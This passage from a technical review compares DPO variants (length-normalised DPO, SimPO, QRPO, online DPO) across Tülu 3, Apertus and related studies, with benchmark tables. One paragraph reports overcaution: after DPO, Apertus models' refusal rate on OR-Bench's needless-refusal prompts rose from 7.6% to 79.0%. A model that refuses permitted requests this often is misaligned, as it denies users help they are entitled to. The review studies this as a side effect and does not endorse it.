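Users of the released SimPO models also noticed the trade-off. After they complained about weak results on GSM8K and MMLU, Meng and colleagues retrained Llama 3 8B Instruct at lower learning rates. Training at 10⁻⁶, the rate used for the released model, had raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 26.0 to 53.7 but lowered the GSM8K score from 78.5 to 57.4, as measured in a newer test set-up. Halving the rate gave 44.6 on AlpacaEval 2 and 77.0 on GSM8K. Adding an imitation loss on the chosen answer, like the NLL term in Llama 3, similarly raised SimPO's GSM8K score from 55.7 to 64.1 and lowered its AlpacaEval 2 score from 53.7 to 41.4.

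The trade-off did not appear on Google's Gemma 2 9B, where SimPO raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 51.1 to 72.4, compared with 67.8 for DPO, and left GSM8K and MMLU almost unchanged. SimPO also moved the model from 36th to 25th place on Chatbot Arena, so human voters confirmed at least part of the gain. SimPO's lead over DPO narrowed when Meng and colleagues improved the preference data by using a stronger reward model to rank Llama 3 8B Instruct's answers. Both methods then won 47.5% of AlpacaEval 2 comparisons without the length correction.

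### Does normalisation help DPO itself?

Normalisation was essential to SimPO. Without it, SimPO's length-corrected win rate on the first Mistral model fell from 21.5% to 11.9%, and the model produced long, repetitive answers. DPO needs it less, because comparing each answer with the reference model already removes part of the effect of length. Meng and colleagues found that the rank correlation between an answer's length and the model's average log-probability was 0.82 for SimPO without normalisation, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO with it.

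Meng and colleagues then tested length-normalised DPO directly, in the paper's most relevant experiment for Tülu 3. On the Mistral model trained on the original UltraFeedback answers, normalisation raised DPO's AlpacaEval 2 score from 15.1 to 21.0 and its Arena-Hard score from 10.4 to 15.2, nearly matching SimPO. On Mistral 7B Instruct, it lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score from 26.8 to 21.7 and the Arena-Hard score from 16.3 to 15.6. They attribute the difference to length bias in the data, which was strong in the original UltraFeedback pairs, whereas the chosen and rejected answers that Mistral Instruct wrote were about equally long.

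This explanation partly supports the Tülu 3 choice, because Lambert and colleagues ran their comparison on UltraFeedback, where normalisation has the most to correct. If it is right, the benefit may not carry over to pairs of similar length. The negative result is less certain than it looks, because Meng and colleagues do not publish a search range for this variant, and a poorly chosen β could have caused the drop.

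*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) also found no advantage for the plain normalised loss. On the first version of AlpacaEval, the normalised loss scored 93.0% against standard DPO's 94.7% with Mistral 7B Instruct, 91.3% against 91.7% with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and 78.4% against 79.6% with an OLMo 7B SFT checkpoint. Adding a regularisation term put the normalised loss ahead on the OLMo model but not on the others. The first AlpacaEval does not correct for length, so it may penalise a loss that shortens answers.

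### Similar at best, different in robustness

A developer with a small budget may care less about a loss's best possible result than about how easily it gives a good one. Ahrabian and colleagues studied this for DPO, SimPO and length-normalised DPO, which they call LN-DPO. They trained Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium on a dataset of safe and unsafe answers, tested it on prompts about helpfulness and safety from a different dataset, and scored the results with a reward model. They varied β, γ, the learning rate and the number of epochs, and used about 86,000 GPU hours in total.

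At their best settings, DPO, LN-DPO and SimPO performed almost equally well. In direct comparisons with DPO, LN-DPO won 49.5% of the time and lost 49.0%, while SimPO won 51.1% and lost 47.5%. But LN-DPO's answers were 16% shorter than DPO's, and its KL divergence from the SFT checkpoint was 26% lower.

The losses differed away from their best settings. DPO's results fell sharply between its best run and the run at the bottom of its top quarter, while SimPO's and LN-DPO's held up better. At that level, DPO won only 44.3% of comparisons with SimPO. Ahrabian and colleagues recommend SimPO as a starting point, and LN-DPO for developers worried that the model will drift and lose other abilities.

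Part of DPO's fragility may come from the hyperparameter search. β ranged from 0.01 to 0.5 for DPO, a factor of 50, but only from 1 to 3.5 for LN-DPO. A wider range contains more bad settings, and Ahrabian and colleagues note that many DPO runs failed to learn anything beyond the SFT model. The lowest learning rate tested was 10⁻⁶, twice the highest that Tülu 3 used, and the tests covered neither mathematics nor code. The results are reasonable evidence that normalised losses are easier to tune for short chat answers, but not that they are better in general.

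It also doesn't directly support a β of 5, which was outside the range it tested. Most of the best LN-DPO runs had a β between 1 and 2. The models' answers were only about 100 tokens long, so if the training answers were of similar length, these values act like 0.01 to 0.02 in the standard loss. A β of 5 on 250-token answers acts like 0.02, the upper end of that range. The two recipes may therefore keep the model similarly close to its reference model, despite their different β values.

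### How the setting spread

The loss was first reused on the Allen Institute's own models. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies length-normalised DPO with a β of 5 to OLMo 2's 7-billion-parameter SFT checkpoint, using the official preference data, and calls this the "OLMo setting". For *Olmo 3*, the developers kept the loss and the β of 5. They report varying the learning rate and dataset size for the DPO stage, but not the loss or β.

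The Olmo 3 team also adjusted the lengths of the preference pairs to encourage concise answers from the version that answers without extended reasoning. This suggests that dividing by length isn't enough to prevent wordiness.

The setting has become something of a default outside the institute. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a study of preference datasets, applied the normalised loss to SFT checkpoints from several developers, citing the Tülu 3 recommendation. It used a β of 5 for most of them, including SmolLM3, which Hugging Face had trained with APO-zero. One exception was the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, with a β of 0.5. The study changed only the data for each model, so it did not test the choice of loss. The developers of Apertus, a Swiss family of open models, did compare objectives in a wider search.

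The most recent example is a small mathematics model that Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues (2026) describe in *Limite 1B*. They took the loss from Ahrabian and colleagues but used a β of 5, rather than the 1 to 2 that worked best in that earlier work. Their preference pairs were the mathematics part of the Olmo 3 data, and training lasted one epoch, or 140 updates of 128 pairs. They justify the normalised loss by arguing that a summed margin partly reflects length rather than quality. They report no run with another loss or β.

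Their results show that normalisation does not stop answers from getting longer. The table gives scores before and after DPO under two limits on answer length, and the average length under the higher limit.

| Mathematics test | Score, limit of 61,440 tokens | Score, limit of 126,976 tokens | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 77.1 → 80.5 | 79.6 → 87.3 | 27,725 → 35,506 |
| AIME 2026 | 81.7 → 83.5 | 81.8 → 91.3 | 24,219 → 32,800 |
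| HMMT February 2025 | 70.4 → 76.2 | 72.4 → 81.8 | 35,037 → 42,709 |
| HMMT February 2026 | 64.7 → 62.4 | 66.5 → 74.2 | 37,825 → 44,842 |
| Apex Shortlist | 23.3 → 21.8 | 25.3 → 34.5 | 50,485 → 59,860 |
| BeyondAIME | 57.2 → 52.3 | 59.4 → 66.0 | 39,323 → 49,517 |
| ArXivMath May 2026 | 20.1 → 15.4 | 20.5 → 24.7 | 40,908 → 65,128 |

DPO made the answers 19% to 59% longer. Every score improved with the higher limit on answer length, but four of the seven fell with the lower one, probably because more answers were cut off. Length normalisation prevents length from inflating the margin, but a model can still learn to write long answers if the preferred answers in its training pairs are long.

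Answers this long also make a β of 5 a loose setting. On a 10,000-token answer, it acts like a β of 0.0005 in the standard loss, which is 200 times looser than Zephyr's setting. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) instead describes standard DPO with a β of 0.5 and log-probabilities summed over answers in sequences of up to 64,000 tokens. For a 10,000-token answer, that is 1,000 times as strict as Limite 1B's setting.

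## Does length-normalised DPO still win after a wider search?

The Apertus team, from ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss supercomputing centre CSCS, ran the wider search that Tülu 3 lacked. They tried standard DPO with 60 combinations of settings, and its best run still finished 1.4 points behind the best run of length-normalised DPO. That length-normalised run used a β of 25, compared with 5 in Tülu 3. A run with Tülu 3's settings scored very well on chat but badly on reasoning and code. For the released 8-billion-parameter model, the team used an online version of DPO instead of either offline loss.

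### Quantile rewards in Apertus 1.0

The first Apertus models, released in 2025, used quantile reward policy optimisation (QRPO), which gives each answer its own target instead of learning which of two answers is better, as DPO does. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) starts from the same equation as DPO, in which an answer's reward is β · h(y) + β · log Z(x), where h is the log-ratio of the optimal policy to the reference model. The last term cancels when DPO compares two answers to the same prompt, but QRPO has to calculate it. Z(x) is the average of exp(r / β) over the reference model's answers, so it depends only on the distribution of their rewards. Estimating it from samples is impractical because rare answers with high rewards dominate the average. Matrenok and colleagues calculate that a usable estimate would take about 10⁴⁰ samples if the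 rewards follow a standard normal distribution and β is 0.1.

They therefore replace the reward with its quantile q, the share of the reference model's answers that score no higher. The quantiles of the reference model's own answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the reward model, so Z has an exact value. The loss for one answer is then a squared distance from a target:

Z = β · (exp(1/β) − 1)

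loss = (q − β · log Z − β · h(y))²

With β at 0.1, Z is about 2,200 and β · log Z is about 0.77. For an answer that beats everything the reference model wrote, q is 1 and the loss reaches zero at a log-ratio of 2.3, when the answer is ten times as probable as it was originally. For a middling answer, with q at 0.5, the target log-ratio is −2.7, or about a fifteenth of the original probability. Only answers above the 77th percentile should gain probability. Unlike DPO, QRPO penalises the model when a top answer becomes less probable, even if a bad answer's probability falls faster.

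Matrenok and colleagues trained 225 models with each of four methods, including QRPO, DPO and SimPO. When they started from Tülu 3's 8-billion-parameter SFT checkpoint and trained on UltraFeedback prompts, QRPO scored 49.8% on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length, compared with 47.0% for SimPO and 39.4% for DPO. With Mistral 7B Instruct, all three scored 38.8%. On LeetCode problems, the SFT checkpoint's solutions passed 20.9% of the test cases, compared with 30.2% after DPO and 32.7% after QRPO. QRPO was therefore at least competitive, but its lead depended on the starting model.

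In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) used a length-normalised QRPO for Apertus 1.0, citing Tülu 3 as the inspiration. They kept Tülu 3's β of 5 but divided it by the answer's length everywhere in the loss, giving an average effective β of about 0.03. To estimate the quantiles, they scored ten answers per prompt sampled from their SFT checkpoint.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues also compared QRPO with DPO on the same pairs, each with and without normalisation. Normalisation consistently helped both losses. QRPO and DPO performed similarly at 8 billion parameters, and QRPO did better at 70 billion. They report these results without numbers, so readers cannot judge the size of any difference or how well they tuned DPO. The Apertus team included two of QRPO's inventors, Matrenok and Moalla.

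Apertus 1.5 went back to DPO. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) does not explain the change in its account of preference training, but there are plausible reasons. QRPO had shown no advantage at 8 billion parameters. It also needs a new set of scored reference answers whenever the starting checkpoint changes, while DPO can reuse the same pairs. This difference matters because the team compared methods on several successive checkpoints.

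### Sixty runs against sixteen

Xu and colleagues started both searches from the SFT checkpoint of the 8-billion-parameter Apertus 1.0 and averaged the scores on 16 tests. For standard DPO, they combined four learning rates from 5 × 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁶, five values of β from 0.01 to 1, and three batch sizes. The best run used a β of 0.05, a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, and batches of 512 pairs, and scored 4.1 points above the SFT checkpoint. The ten best runs were within half a point of one another.

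The search for the normalised loss was smaller, covering four learning rates and four values of β from 0.5 to 25, all with batches of 128. The best run, with a β of 25 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, gained 5.5 points. Since 25 was the highest β in the grid, Xu and colleagues also tried 50 and 100, which gained at most 4.4 and 3.2 points.

Standard DPO had almost four times as many runs as the normalised loss in the main grids and was tried at two more batch sizes, so the imbalance favours standard DPO here, unlike in Tülu 3's comparison. When both used batches of 128, standard DPO's best average was 51.6, 1.8 points below that of the normalised loss. The learning rate does not explain the lead either. At 5 × 10⁻⁷, the rate of the best standard run, the normalised loss with a β of 25 still gained 5.1 points.

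Both losses also seem to have worked best with a similar pull towards the reference model. In the length-normalised loss, a β of 25 acts like a standard β of 0.1 on a 250-token answer and 0.05 on a 500-token answer. Nine of the ten best standard runs used one of those two values. If the training answers were about that long, normalisation itself is the likeliest source of the remaining difference.

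The table compares the best run of each loss with a length-normalised DPO run that used Tülu 3's settings for its 8-billion-parameter model, and with the released Apertus 1.0 Instruct.

| Test | SFT | Standard DPO, best run | Normalised, β = 25, rate 10⁻⁶ | Normalised, β = 5, rate 5 × 10⁻⁷ | Apertus 1.0 Instruct (QRPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (chat) | 5.1 | 37.7 | 30.2 | 44.1 | 12.9 |
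| IFEval (exact instructions) | 60.1 | 58.0 | 64.1 | 58.4 | 68.4 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 58.9 | 62.5 | 62.0 | 61.9 | 61.7 |
| BigBenchHard (reasoning) | 54.1 | 55.1 | 53.6 | 32.5 | 55.0 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 56.6 | 67.3 | 68.8 | 67.2 | 62.6 |
| HumanEval (code) | 65.0 | 71.1 | 70.2 | 59.6 | 69.2 |
| MBPP (code) | 36.0 | 39.4 | 40.2 | 29.8 | 39.0 |
| ToxiGen (recognising toxicity) | 78.5 | 64.4 | 73.2 | 72.5 | 70.1 |
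| Average of all 16 tests | 47.8 | 51.9 | 53.4 | 50.4 | 51.0 |

The normalised loss's overall lead comes from four tests. It beat standard DPO by about six points on IFEval, a multi-turn version of IFEval, and HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, and by nearly nine on ToxiGen. The best standard DPO run scored below the SFT checkpoint on all four. The two runs were within two points of each other on mathematics, code and knowledge, and standard DPO was well ahead on AlpacaEval. So in this comparison, normalisation helped mostly by limiting the drops that DPO caused on those four tests.

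Apertus 1.0 Instruct gained 3.1 points over the same SFT checkpoint, less than the best run of either DPO loss. This is not a fair test of QRPO, because Hernández-Cano and colleagues trained Apertus on different preference data and included a stage for controversial topics. A low AlpacaEval score also lowers its average. Without AlpacaEval, it averages 53.5, compared with 52.9 for the best standard DPO run and 54.9 for the best length-normalised run. It also had the highest IFEval score of any model in the published results of the two searches.

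Xu and colleagues did not repeat any of these runs with other random seeds, and they used the same tests to pick the winners and to compare them. Still, luck alone is unlikely to explain why two of the 16 normalised runs beat all 60 standard ones by a point or more. These results are better evidence for the normalised loss than Tülu 3's own comparison, at least for this model.

### What chat scores would have picked

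The run with the best average scored only 30.2 on AlpacaEval, so a developer who looked only at that benchmark would have picked a different model. Among the normalised runs with published scores, the run with Tülu 3's β and learning rate had the highest AlpacaEval score, 44.1. However, its BigBenchHard score fell from 54.1 to 32.5 and its MBPP score from 36.0 to 29.8, both far below the SFT checkpoint.

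Some of the fall on BigBenchHard may reflect how the model wrote its answers, since the test requires an exact match with the answer key. The model gained nearly 11 points on GSM8K, which also requires several steps of reasoning, so it had not simply lost the ability to reason. Answer format is a less likely explanation for the lower scores on HumanEval and MBPP, which run the code that a model writes.

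A β of 5 may still have been right for Tülu 3, which had a different base model and different preference pairs, and whose developers consulted a broad set of tests when they chose the settings. The pairs for Apertus 1.5 matched the best of 24 models' answers with the worst, so training on them may have needed to keep the model closer to the reference model. The result does show that copying β from one project to another, as several later teams did, is risky.

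The best runs also lost points on ToxiGen. For Tülu 2, this benchmark measured how often the model wrote toxic text, but here it measures how accurately the model recognises implicit toxicity in a balanced set of statements, so a higher score is better and guessing gives about 50%. All ten of the best standard runs lowered the score, from 78.5 to between 56.8 and 73.6. The best normalised run lost 5.3 points, while a β of 50 or 100 left the score roughly unchanged. Offline DPO raised the score by 3.0 and 5.6 points on two later SFT checkpoints from Apertus 1.5, so the fall was not a general effect of DPO.

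### Offline, online and mixed training

Xu and colleagues chose the normalised loss for offline training, then compared it with online DPO. In online DPO, the current model writes several answers to each prompt in a batch (12 in the final 8-billion-parameter run). Another language model, Qwen3.6-27B, rates how helpful each answer is, and the highest- and lowest-rated answers form a pair. The DPO loss updates the model, which then answers the next batch. This method doesn't require training a separate reward model.

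The online runs used a β of 0.1, no length normalisation and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, five times the offline rate. That rate did best in a sweep of three values, but a software error meant that the answers in the sweep came from the initial model rather than the current one. The sweep runs were therefore offline training on the SFT checkpoint's own answers. At the best rate, they still gained 4.4 points, compared with 3.7 for length-normalised offline DPO on other models' answers. Xu and colleagues then fixed the error and kept the learning rate.

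They compared four ways of using the two kinds of data, starting from an intermediate SFT checkpoint of Apertus 1.5. The sequential version ran offline DPO and then online DPO, and the mixture added 256 offline pairs to the 256 prompts in every online step. The development average covers 33 tests, and the held-out average covers six tests not used during development.

| Training after SFT | Development average | Held-out average | AlpacaEval | IFEval | MMLU-Pro |
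|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.4 | 49.3 | 20.4 | 78.2 | 27.7 |
| Offline, normalised | 54.0 | 50.8 | 49.9 | 80.8 | 36.7 |
| Online | 54.6 | 52.0 | 38.6 | 83.9 | 36.4 |
| Offline, then online | 55.4 | 53.5 | 49.4 | 85.0 | 43.8 |
| Mixture | 55.5 | 53.8 | 41.1 | 85.0 | 45.3 |

The order is the same on both sets of tests, so the developers probably had not merely tuned the combined methods to the development suite. Choosing by AlpacaEval score would again have led to a different pick, since offline DPO scored highest there but had the lowest average of the four.

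The held-out gaps are less reliable than they look because they are averages over only six tests. Nearly half of the mixture's lead over online DPO comes from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The online model scored 25.7% on it, close to the 25% or so expected from guessing and below the SFT checkpoint's 29.0%.

Part of the apparent gain in mathematics may be a better response to the prompt format of GSM8K, the development test. Offline DPO raised the GSM8K score from 73.5 to 81.3, but lowered the score on GSM8K Platinum, a held-out revision of the same test, from 79.7 to 78.3. The GSM8K prompt includes eight worked examples, while the GSM8K Platinum prompt includes none.

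Online and offline DPO differed in the source of the answers, the judge, the learning rate and the use of normalisation, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of fresh answers. The team reports no run of online DPO with the normalised loss.

### Why the two model sizes got different recipes

Xu and colleagues used online DPO alone for the final 8-billion-parameter model. They had repeated the comparison of offline, online and mixed training on four final SFT checkpoints, and online DPO now matched the mixture, though they give no scores for this repeat. The combined methods' lead on the intermediate checkpoint did not justify a second stream of data or another training stage.

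Online DPO was also better than offline DPO at teaching the model to follow exact instructions. Applied directly to the SFT checkpoint, it raised the IFEval score from 80.2 to 86.1, while offline DPO left it almost unchanged at 80.0. Reinforcement learning with a program that checked the constraints reached a similar score, 85.8. In the released pipeline, online DPO follows reinforcement learning and brings the score to 89.6.

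This final DPO stage raised the average score on the 37-test development suite from 49.3 to 54.8. Almost a quarter of that gain came from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. Reinforcement learning had cut the model's score there from 50.8 to 27.6, and DPO raised it to 75.5, so some of the gain only recovered points lost during reinforcement learning.

DPO also had a serious side effect that the average doesn't capture. On the hard subset of OR-Bench, a test for needless refusals, the model's refusal rate rose from 7.6% to 79.0% during DPO. In the 70-billion-parameter model, it rose from 24.7% to 67.6%. Xu and colleagues caution that some of these prompts deserve a refusal, so only the trend is meaningful, but the increase is very large. About a tenth of the preference prompts came from safety datasets, which may have taught the models to refuse too readily.

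The 8-billion-parameter recipe did not work at 70 billion. On the SFT checkpoint of the larger Apertus 1.0, online DPO with the same β and learning rate shortened the average answer from 280 tokens to 160. The coding score fell from 60.5 to 44.3 and the mathematics score from 27.2 to 20.7. The overall average still rose from 46.3 to 47.6 because of gains in areas such as following the Apertus charter, the developers' published principles for the model's behaviour. With a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ and a β of 0.25, the overall average reached 49.1 and the coding score hardly changed.

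Short answers were a particular problem for the larger Apertus 1.5, because reinforcement learning had already cut its average answer from 367 tokens to 253. Xu and colleagues compared three kinds of DPO from that checkpoint:

| Measure | After reinforcement learning | Offline | Mixture | Online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall average | 54.0 | 56.1 | 55.6 | 55.5 |
| Chat | 19.5 | 39.5 | 24.4 | 24.2 |
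| Exact instruction following | 88.5 | 84.1 | 88.6 | 88.5 |
| Knowledge | 59.4 | 56.4 | 61.7 | 61.7 |
| Mathematics | 35.7 | 34.2 | 35.6 | 36.0 |
| Code | 74.1 | 75.7 | 75.7 | 74.5 |
| Average answer length (tokens) | 253 | 501 | 242 | 231 |
| Degenerate answers (%) | 10.6 | 10.6 | 1.1 | 2.2 |

Offline DPO doubled both answer length and the chat score, but it made the model worse at knowledge questions and following exact instructions. It also did not reduce degenerate answers, in which the text breaks down. Online DPO had nearly the opposite strengths. It learns only from the model's own answers, so if those are all short, it has few long examples to learn from. The offline pairs can supply long examples because they contain other models' answers.

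The final recipe therefore runs offline DPO first, to restore answer length, and then online DPO. The finished model's answers average 495 tokens, and 3.3% of them are degenerate. Its AlpacaEval score is 59.4, up from 25.9 after reinforcement learning, while its IFEval score fell by only one point.

Online DPO may not have been tested well enough at this size, because the online and mixed runs in the table used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, which had already harmed the older 70-billion-parameter model. The developers halved that rate for the final run. The offline stage kept the β of 25 and the learning rate of 10⁻⁶ that had worked best on a model about a ninth of the size.

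### How the best settings move

Mahadik and colleagues' study of DPO settings helps explain why the recipe failed to transfer. They trained five Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on the same SFT data and then applied standard DPO. For DPO they used the preference pairs made for Olmo 3, from which the Apertus team had taken the prompts but not the answers. They tried the same nine combinations of three learning rates and three values of β, from 0.01 to 0.04, on every model, and added runs at most sizes where the results looked promising. They ranked the results using four chat benchmarks and seven tests of specific skills. The table gives the learning rate of the best run at each size.

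| Parameters | All eleven tests | Chat benchmarks | Skill tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1.7 billion | 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 4 billion | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 8 billion | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 14 billion | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 4 × 10⁻⁶ |

Over all eleven tests, the best learning rate fell twentyfold between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters. The Tülu 3 and Apertus developers also used lower rates for their largest models. But the trend reverses between the two smallest models and hardly appears in the skill tests. Several of the best rates are also at the edge of the range tested, so the true optimum may lie outside it.

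On the chat benchmarks, the full rankings of the nine shared settings agreed fairly well between the two smallest models (correlation 0.70) and among the three largest (0.48 to 0.82). Every correlation between the two groups was negative, so a setting that worked well on a small model tended to work badly on a large one. The best overall setting for the 1.7-billion-parameter model gave the worst result of the nine on the 4-billion one.

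Changing the preference data could do as much harm. Mahadik and colleagues tested the same nine settings on UltraFeedback, starting from the same SFT checkpoints. At 0.6 billion parameters, the same setting was best on both datasets, but at 8 and 14 billion, the best setting for each dataset was the worst for the other. On UltraFeedback, the highest learning rate tested worked best at every model size, perhaps partly because the dataset is smaller. One pass over it took about 470 updates, compared with 2,030 for the Olmo 3 pairs, so each update had to change the model more.

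The best β also differs between this study and the Apertus search. On the Olmo 3 pairs, a β of 0.01, the lowest value tested, gave the best overall result at all five sizes. For a 500-token answer, this β constrains the model as weakly as Tülu 3's normalised setting, which did so much damage in Apertus. The two projects used different base models and different answers to largely the same prompts, and it is unclear which difference changed the best β.

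A large search for every new model may still be unnecessary. Mahadik and colleagues found that the ranking of settings 30% of the way through training correlated with the final ranking at 0.63 to 0.90, depending on model size. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the setting that led at that point also finished first. They ran each setting with only one seed and did not test the normalised loss, so their results don't show whether normalisation makes settings easier to transfer. There is a little evidence from Apertus that it might. When Xu and colleagues moved their normalised settings from Apertus 1.0 to an Apertus 1.5 checkpoint of the same size, raising the learning rate fivefold changed the averages by no more than 0.1 points.

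## Did preference data matter more than the objective?

Where a comparison is possible, changing the preference pairs usually affected scores more than switching between well-tuned losses. Ivison and colleagues also ranked data above the algorithm in their 2024 comparison of DPO and PPO. Learning rate, β and training length could matter more than either the data or the loss. These rankings are rough because developers rarely varied the data and the loss in the same experiment. The Tülu 3 team, for instance, chose its loss early and then tested its data with that loss.

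### Tülu 3's data experiments

Lambert and colleagues published average scores for 14 of the preference mixes they tried. The scores ranged from 60.54 to 62.27, a spread of 1.7 points. In their comparison of methods, normalisation added about half a point when the other settings were similar, while changing only the settings of normalised DPO moved its average by more than ten points.

The 14 mixes shared much of their content, so the spread probably understates the effect of a complete change of data. Training on the final mixes instead of UltraFeedback alone raised scores by 1.8 points at 8 billion parameters and 3.3 at 70 billion. Lambert and colleagues think the larger model gained more because most of UltraFeedback's answers came from models weaker than the one they were training. The final mixes were also four to five times as large as UltraFeedback, so this comparison doesn't isolate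 the effect of data quality.

Other experiments varied one part of the data at a time. Adding unique prompts improved several scores, but adding more pairs from the same prompts did not. Lambert and colleagues expanded UltraFeedback from 64,000 pairs to 383,000 by pairing its answers in more ways. The average score hardly changed, and scores on DROP, GSM8K and AlpacaEval fell slightly.

Prompts not used in SFT worked slightly better than prompts reused from it, but not for every source. With WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots, reused prompts alone gave a better average than reused and new prompts together, and the final mix for the 8-billion-parameter model leaves out the new ones. Including answers from the SFT checkpoint also worked better than using only other models' answers, although the pairs built to include them made up just 7% of that mix.

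The choice of judge made almost no difference. When five models rated the same answers to 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts, the resulting DPO models' average scores ranged from 56.6 with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge to 57.3 with GPT-4o. Replacing the answers helped more. Lambert and colleagues kept the prompts from UltraFeedback and two other public datasets but generated and rated new answers, and the new versions produced better models than the originals. Since the choice of judge mattered so little, the new answers probably account for most of the improvement.

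Preference pairs aimed at a particular skill did not reliably improve it. Synthetic sets for mathematics and code did not raise scores on their target tests and slightly lowered the overall average. A set for exact instruction following did improve that skill, perhaps because each pair isolated a single fault. GPT-4o rewrote each prompt to relax one constraint, such as a required number of paragraphs, and the answer to the relaxed prompt became the rejected answer to the original.

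Checking the chosen answers for correctness helped little. Lambert and colleagues filtered more than 66,000 further instruction-following pairs, keeping the roughly 26,000 whose chosen answer satisfied every constraint. These pairs raised IFEval by only one point and slightly lowered the average, so the final mix uses unverified pairs.

Even the ranking of two datasets can depend on the training settings. In the learning-rate tests at 70 billion parameters, the final mix did better than an earlier mix at the lower rate but worse at the higher rate. A team that had tried only the higher rate would have kept the older data.

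### Learning from the gap between two weak answers

The Tülu 3 pipeline relied on strong models to write the answers and on about $10,000 worth of GPT-4o ratings. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, showed that training on much weaker answers can work as well, provided one answer in each pair is better than the other. They call this difference in quality the delta.

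Their main example starts from the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 SFT checkpoint, which solves 76.0% of GSM8K problems. The training answers come from two smaller models, Llama 3.2 3B (75.7%) and Llama 3.2 1B (44.4%). In *Research in the Wild*, a talk about the project, Geng and Lambert (2026) report results for different ways of using those answers.

| Further training | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 76.0 |
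| SFT on the 1B model's answers | 46.4 |
| SFT on the 3B model's answers | 70.3 |
| DPO, with the 3B model's answers chosen over the 1B model's | 81.5 |

SFT trains the model to imitate the answers it is given, including their mistakes. After SFT on the 1B model's answers, the trained model scores close to the 1B model itself. In DPO, whatever the chosen and rejected answers have in common largely cancels out. Suppose both small models explain their steps clumsily, but the larger one gets the arithmetic right more often. Clumsy explanations appear in both the chosen and rejected answers, so DPO does little to make them more likely. Correct arithmetic appears more often in the chosen answers, so DPO makes it more likely, and the model can become better than the answers it trained on.

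A simpler experiment shows how far past that level a model can go. Llama 3.2 3B initially averaged 5.9 bold section headings per answer. SFT on answers with three headings lowered this to 4.4. DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the pairs lowered the average to 1.1, and pairs with three headings in both answers left it at 6.1. The difference within each pair therefore determines whether the model writes more or fewer headings, but the pairs don't limit how far the number moves.

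Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple classifier. Each classifier is a list of weights θ, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between θ and the correct weights. Write α for the cosine of that angle. If a better teacher supplies the chosen labels and a worse teacher the rejected ones, training moves the student, on average, in this direction:

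θ(better) / |θ(better)| − θ(worse) / |θ(worse)|

The component of this step towards the correct weights is α(better) − α(worse), which is positive even if both teachers are less accurate than the student. For teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate, the cosines α are about 0.59 and 0.31, so this component is about 0.28.

The rest of the step comes from the teachers' mistakes. It does harm where those mistakes align with the student's own. This rarely happens by chance when there are many weights. For a student that is 80% accurate and has more than 2,000 weights, at least 90% of such pairs of teachers would improve it. Training for too long still spoils the result, because the student begins to fit the teachers' errors.

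The proof helps build intuition but doesn't show what happens in a language model. It uses a simpler loss than DPO, with no reference model, and draws the teachers at random with a fixed accuracy. Language models learn from much of the same text, so they may share mistakes more often than randomly drawn teachers do.

### Matching the Tülu 3 data

Geng and colleagues then replaced the answers in the Tülu 3 preference data, keeping the prompts and the SFT checkpoint. They took every chosen answer from one small model and every rejected answer from a smaller model in the same family, without using a judge to compare them. The table includes separate averages for 11 ability tests and six safety tests. Higher is better for both.

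| Preference pairs | Average | MATH | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT checkpoint) | 57.2 | 31.2 | 12.2 | 71.3 | 93.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 | 39.9 | 15.8 | 72.5 | 92.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 | 40.9 | 24.9 | 75.0 | 89.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 | 42.6 | 36.1 | 78.6 | 85.5 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | 63.0 | 42.6 | 32.8 | 80.4 | 87.3 |

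Training on the best small-model pairs worked as well as training on the original data, although GPT-4o rated their chosen answers 3.98 out of 5, compared with 4.44 for the original data. The same recipe matched the official preference data for OLMo 2 7B, scoring 55.0 against 54.8. When GPT-4o relabelled the best small-model pairs, it agreed with the size rule 80.5% of the time, and training on its labels scored 62.9, compared with 63.4 for the size rule's labels. This agrees with Tülu 3's finding that the choice of judge hardly matters.

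To find how much better the chosen answer should be than the rejected one, Geng and colleagues trained on answers from all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, which ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Results improved as the gap in GPT-4o's ratings grew to about 0.55 points on the five-point scale, then levelled off. Once the chosen answers were about as good as those of the model being trained, improving them further added little.

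Training the model to prefer the 72-billion-parameter model's answers over those of either the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model left it worse than the SFT checkpoint. During training, both the chosen and the rejected answers became less likely. Geng and colleagues suspect that this is especially harmful when both answers are much better than the student's, because DPO then suppresses good behaviour. A strong rejected answer may therefore be a bigger problem than a weak chosen one.

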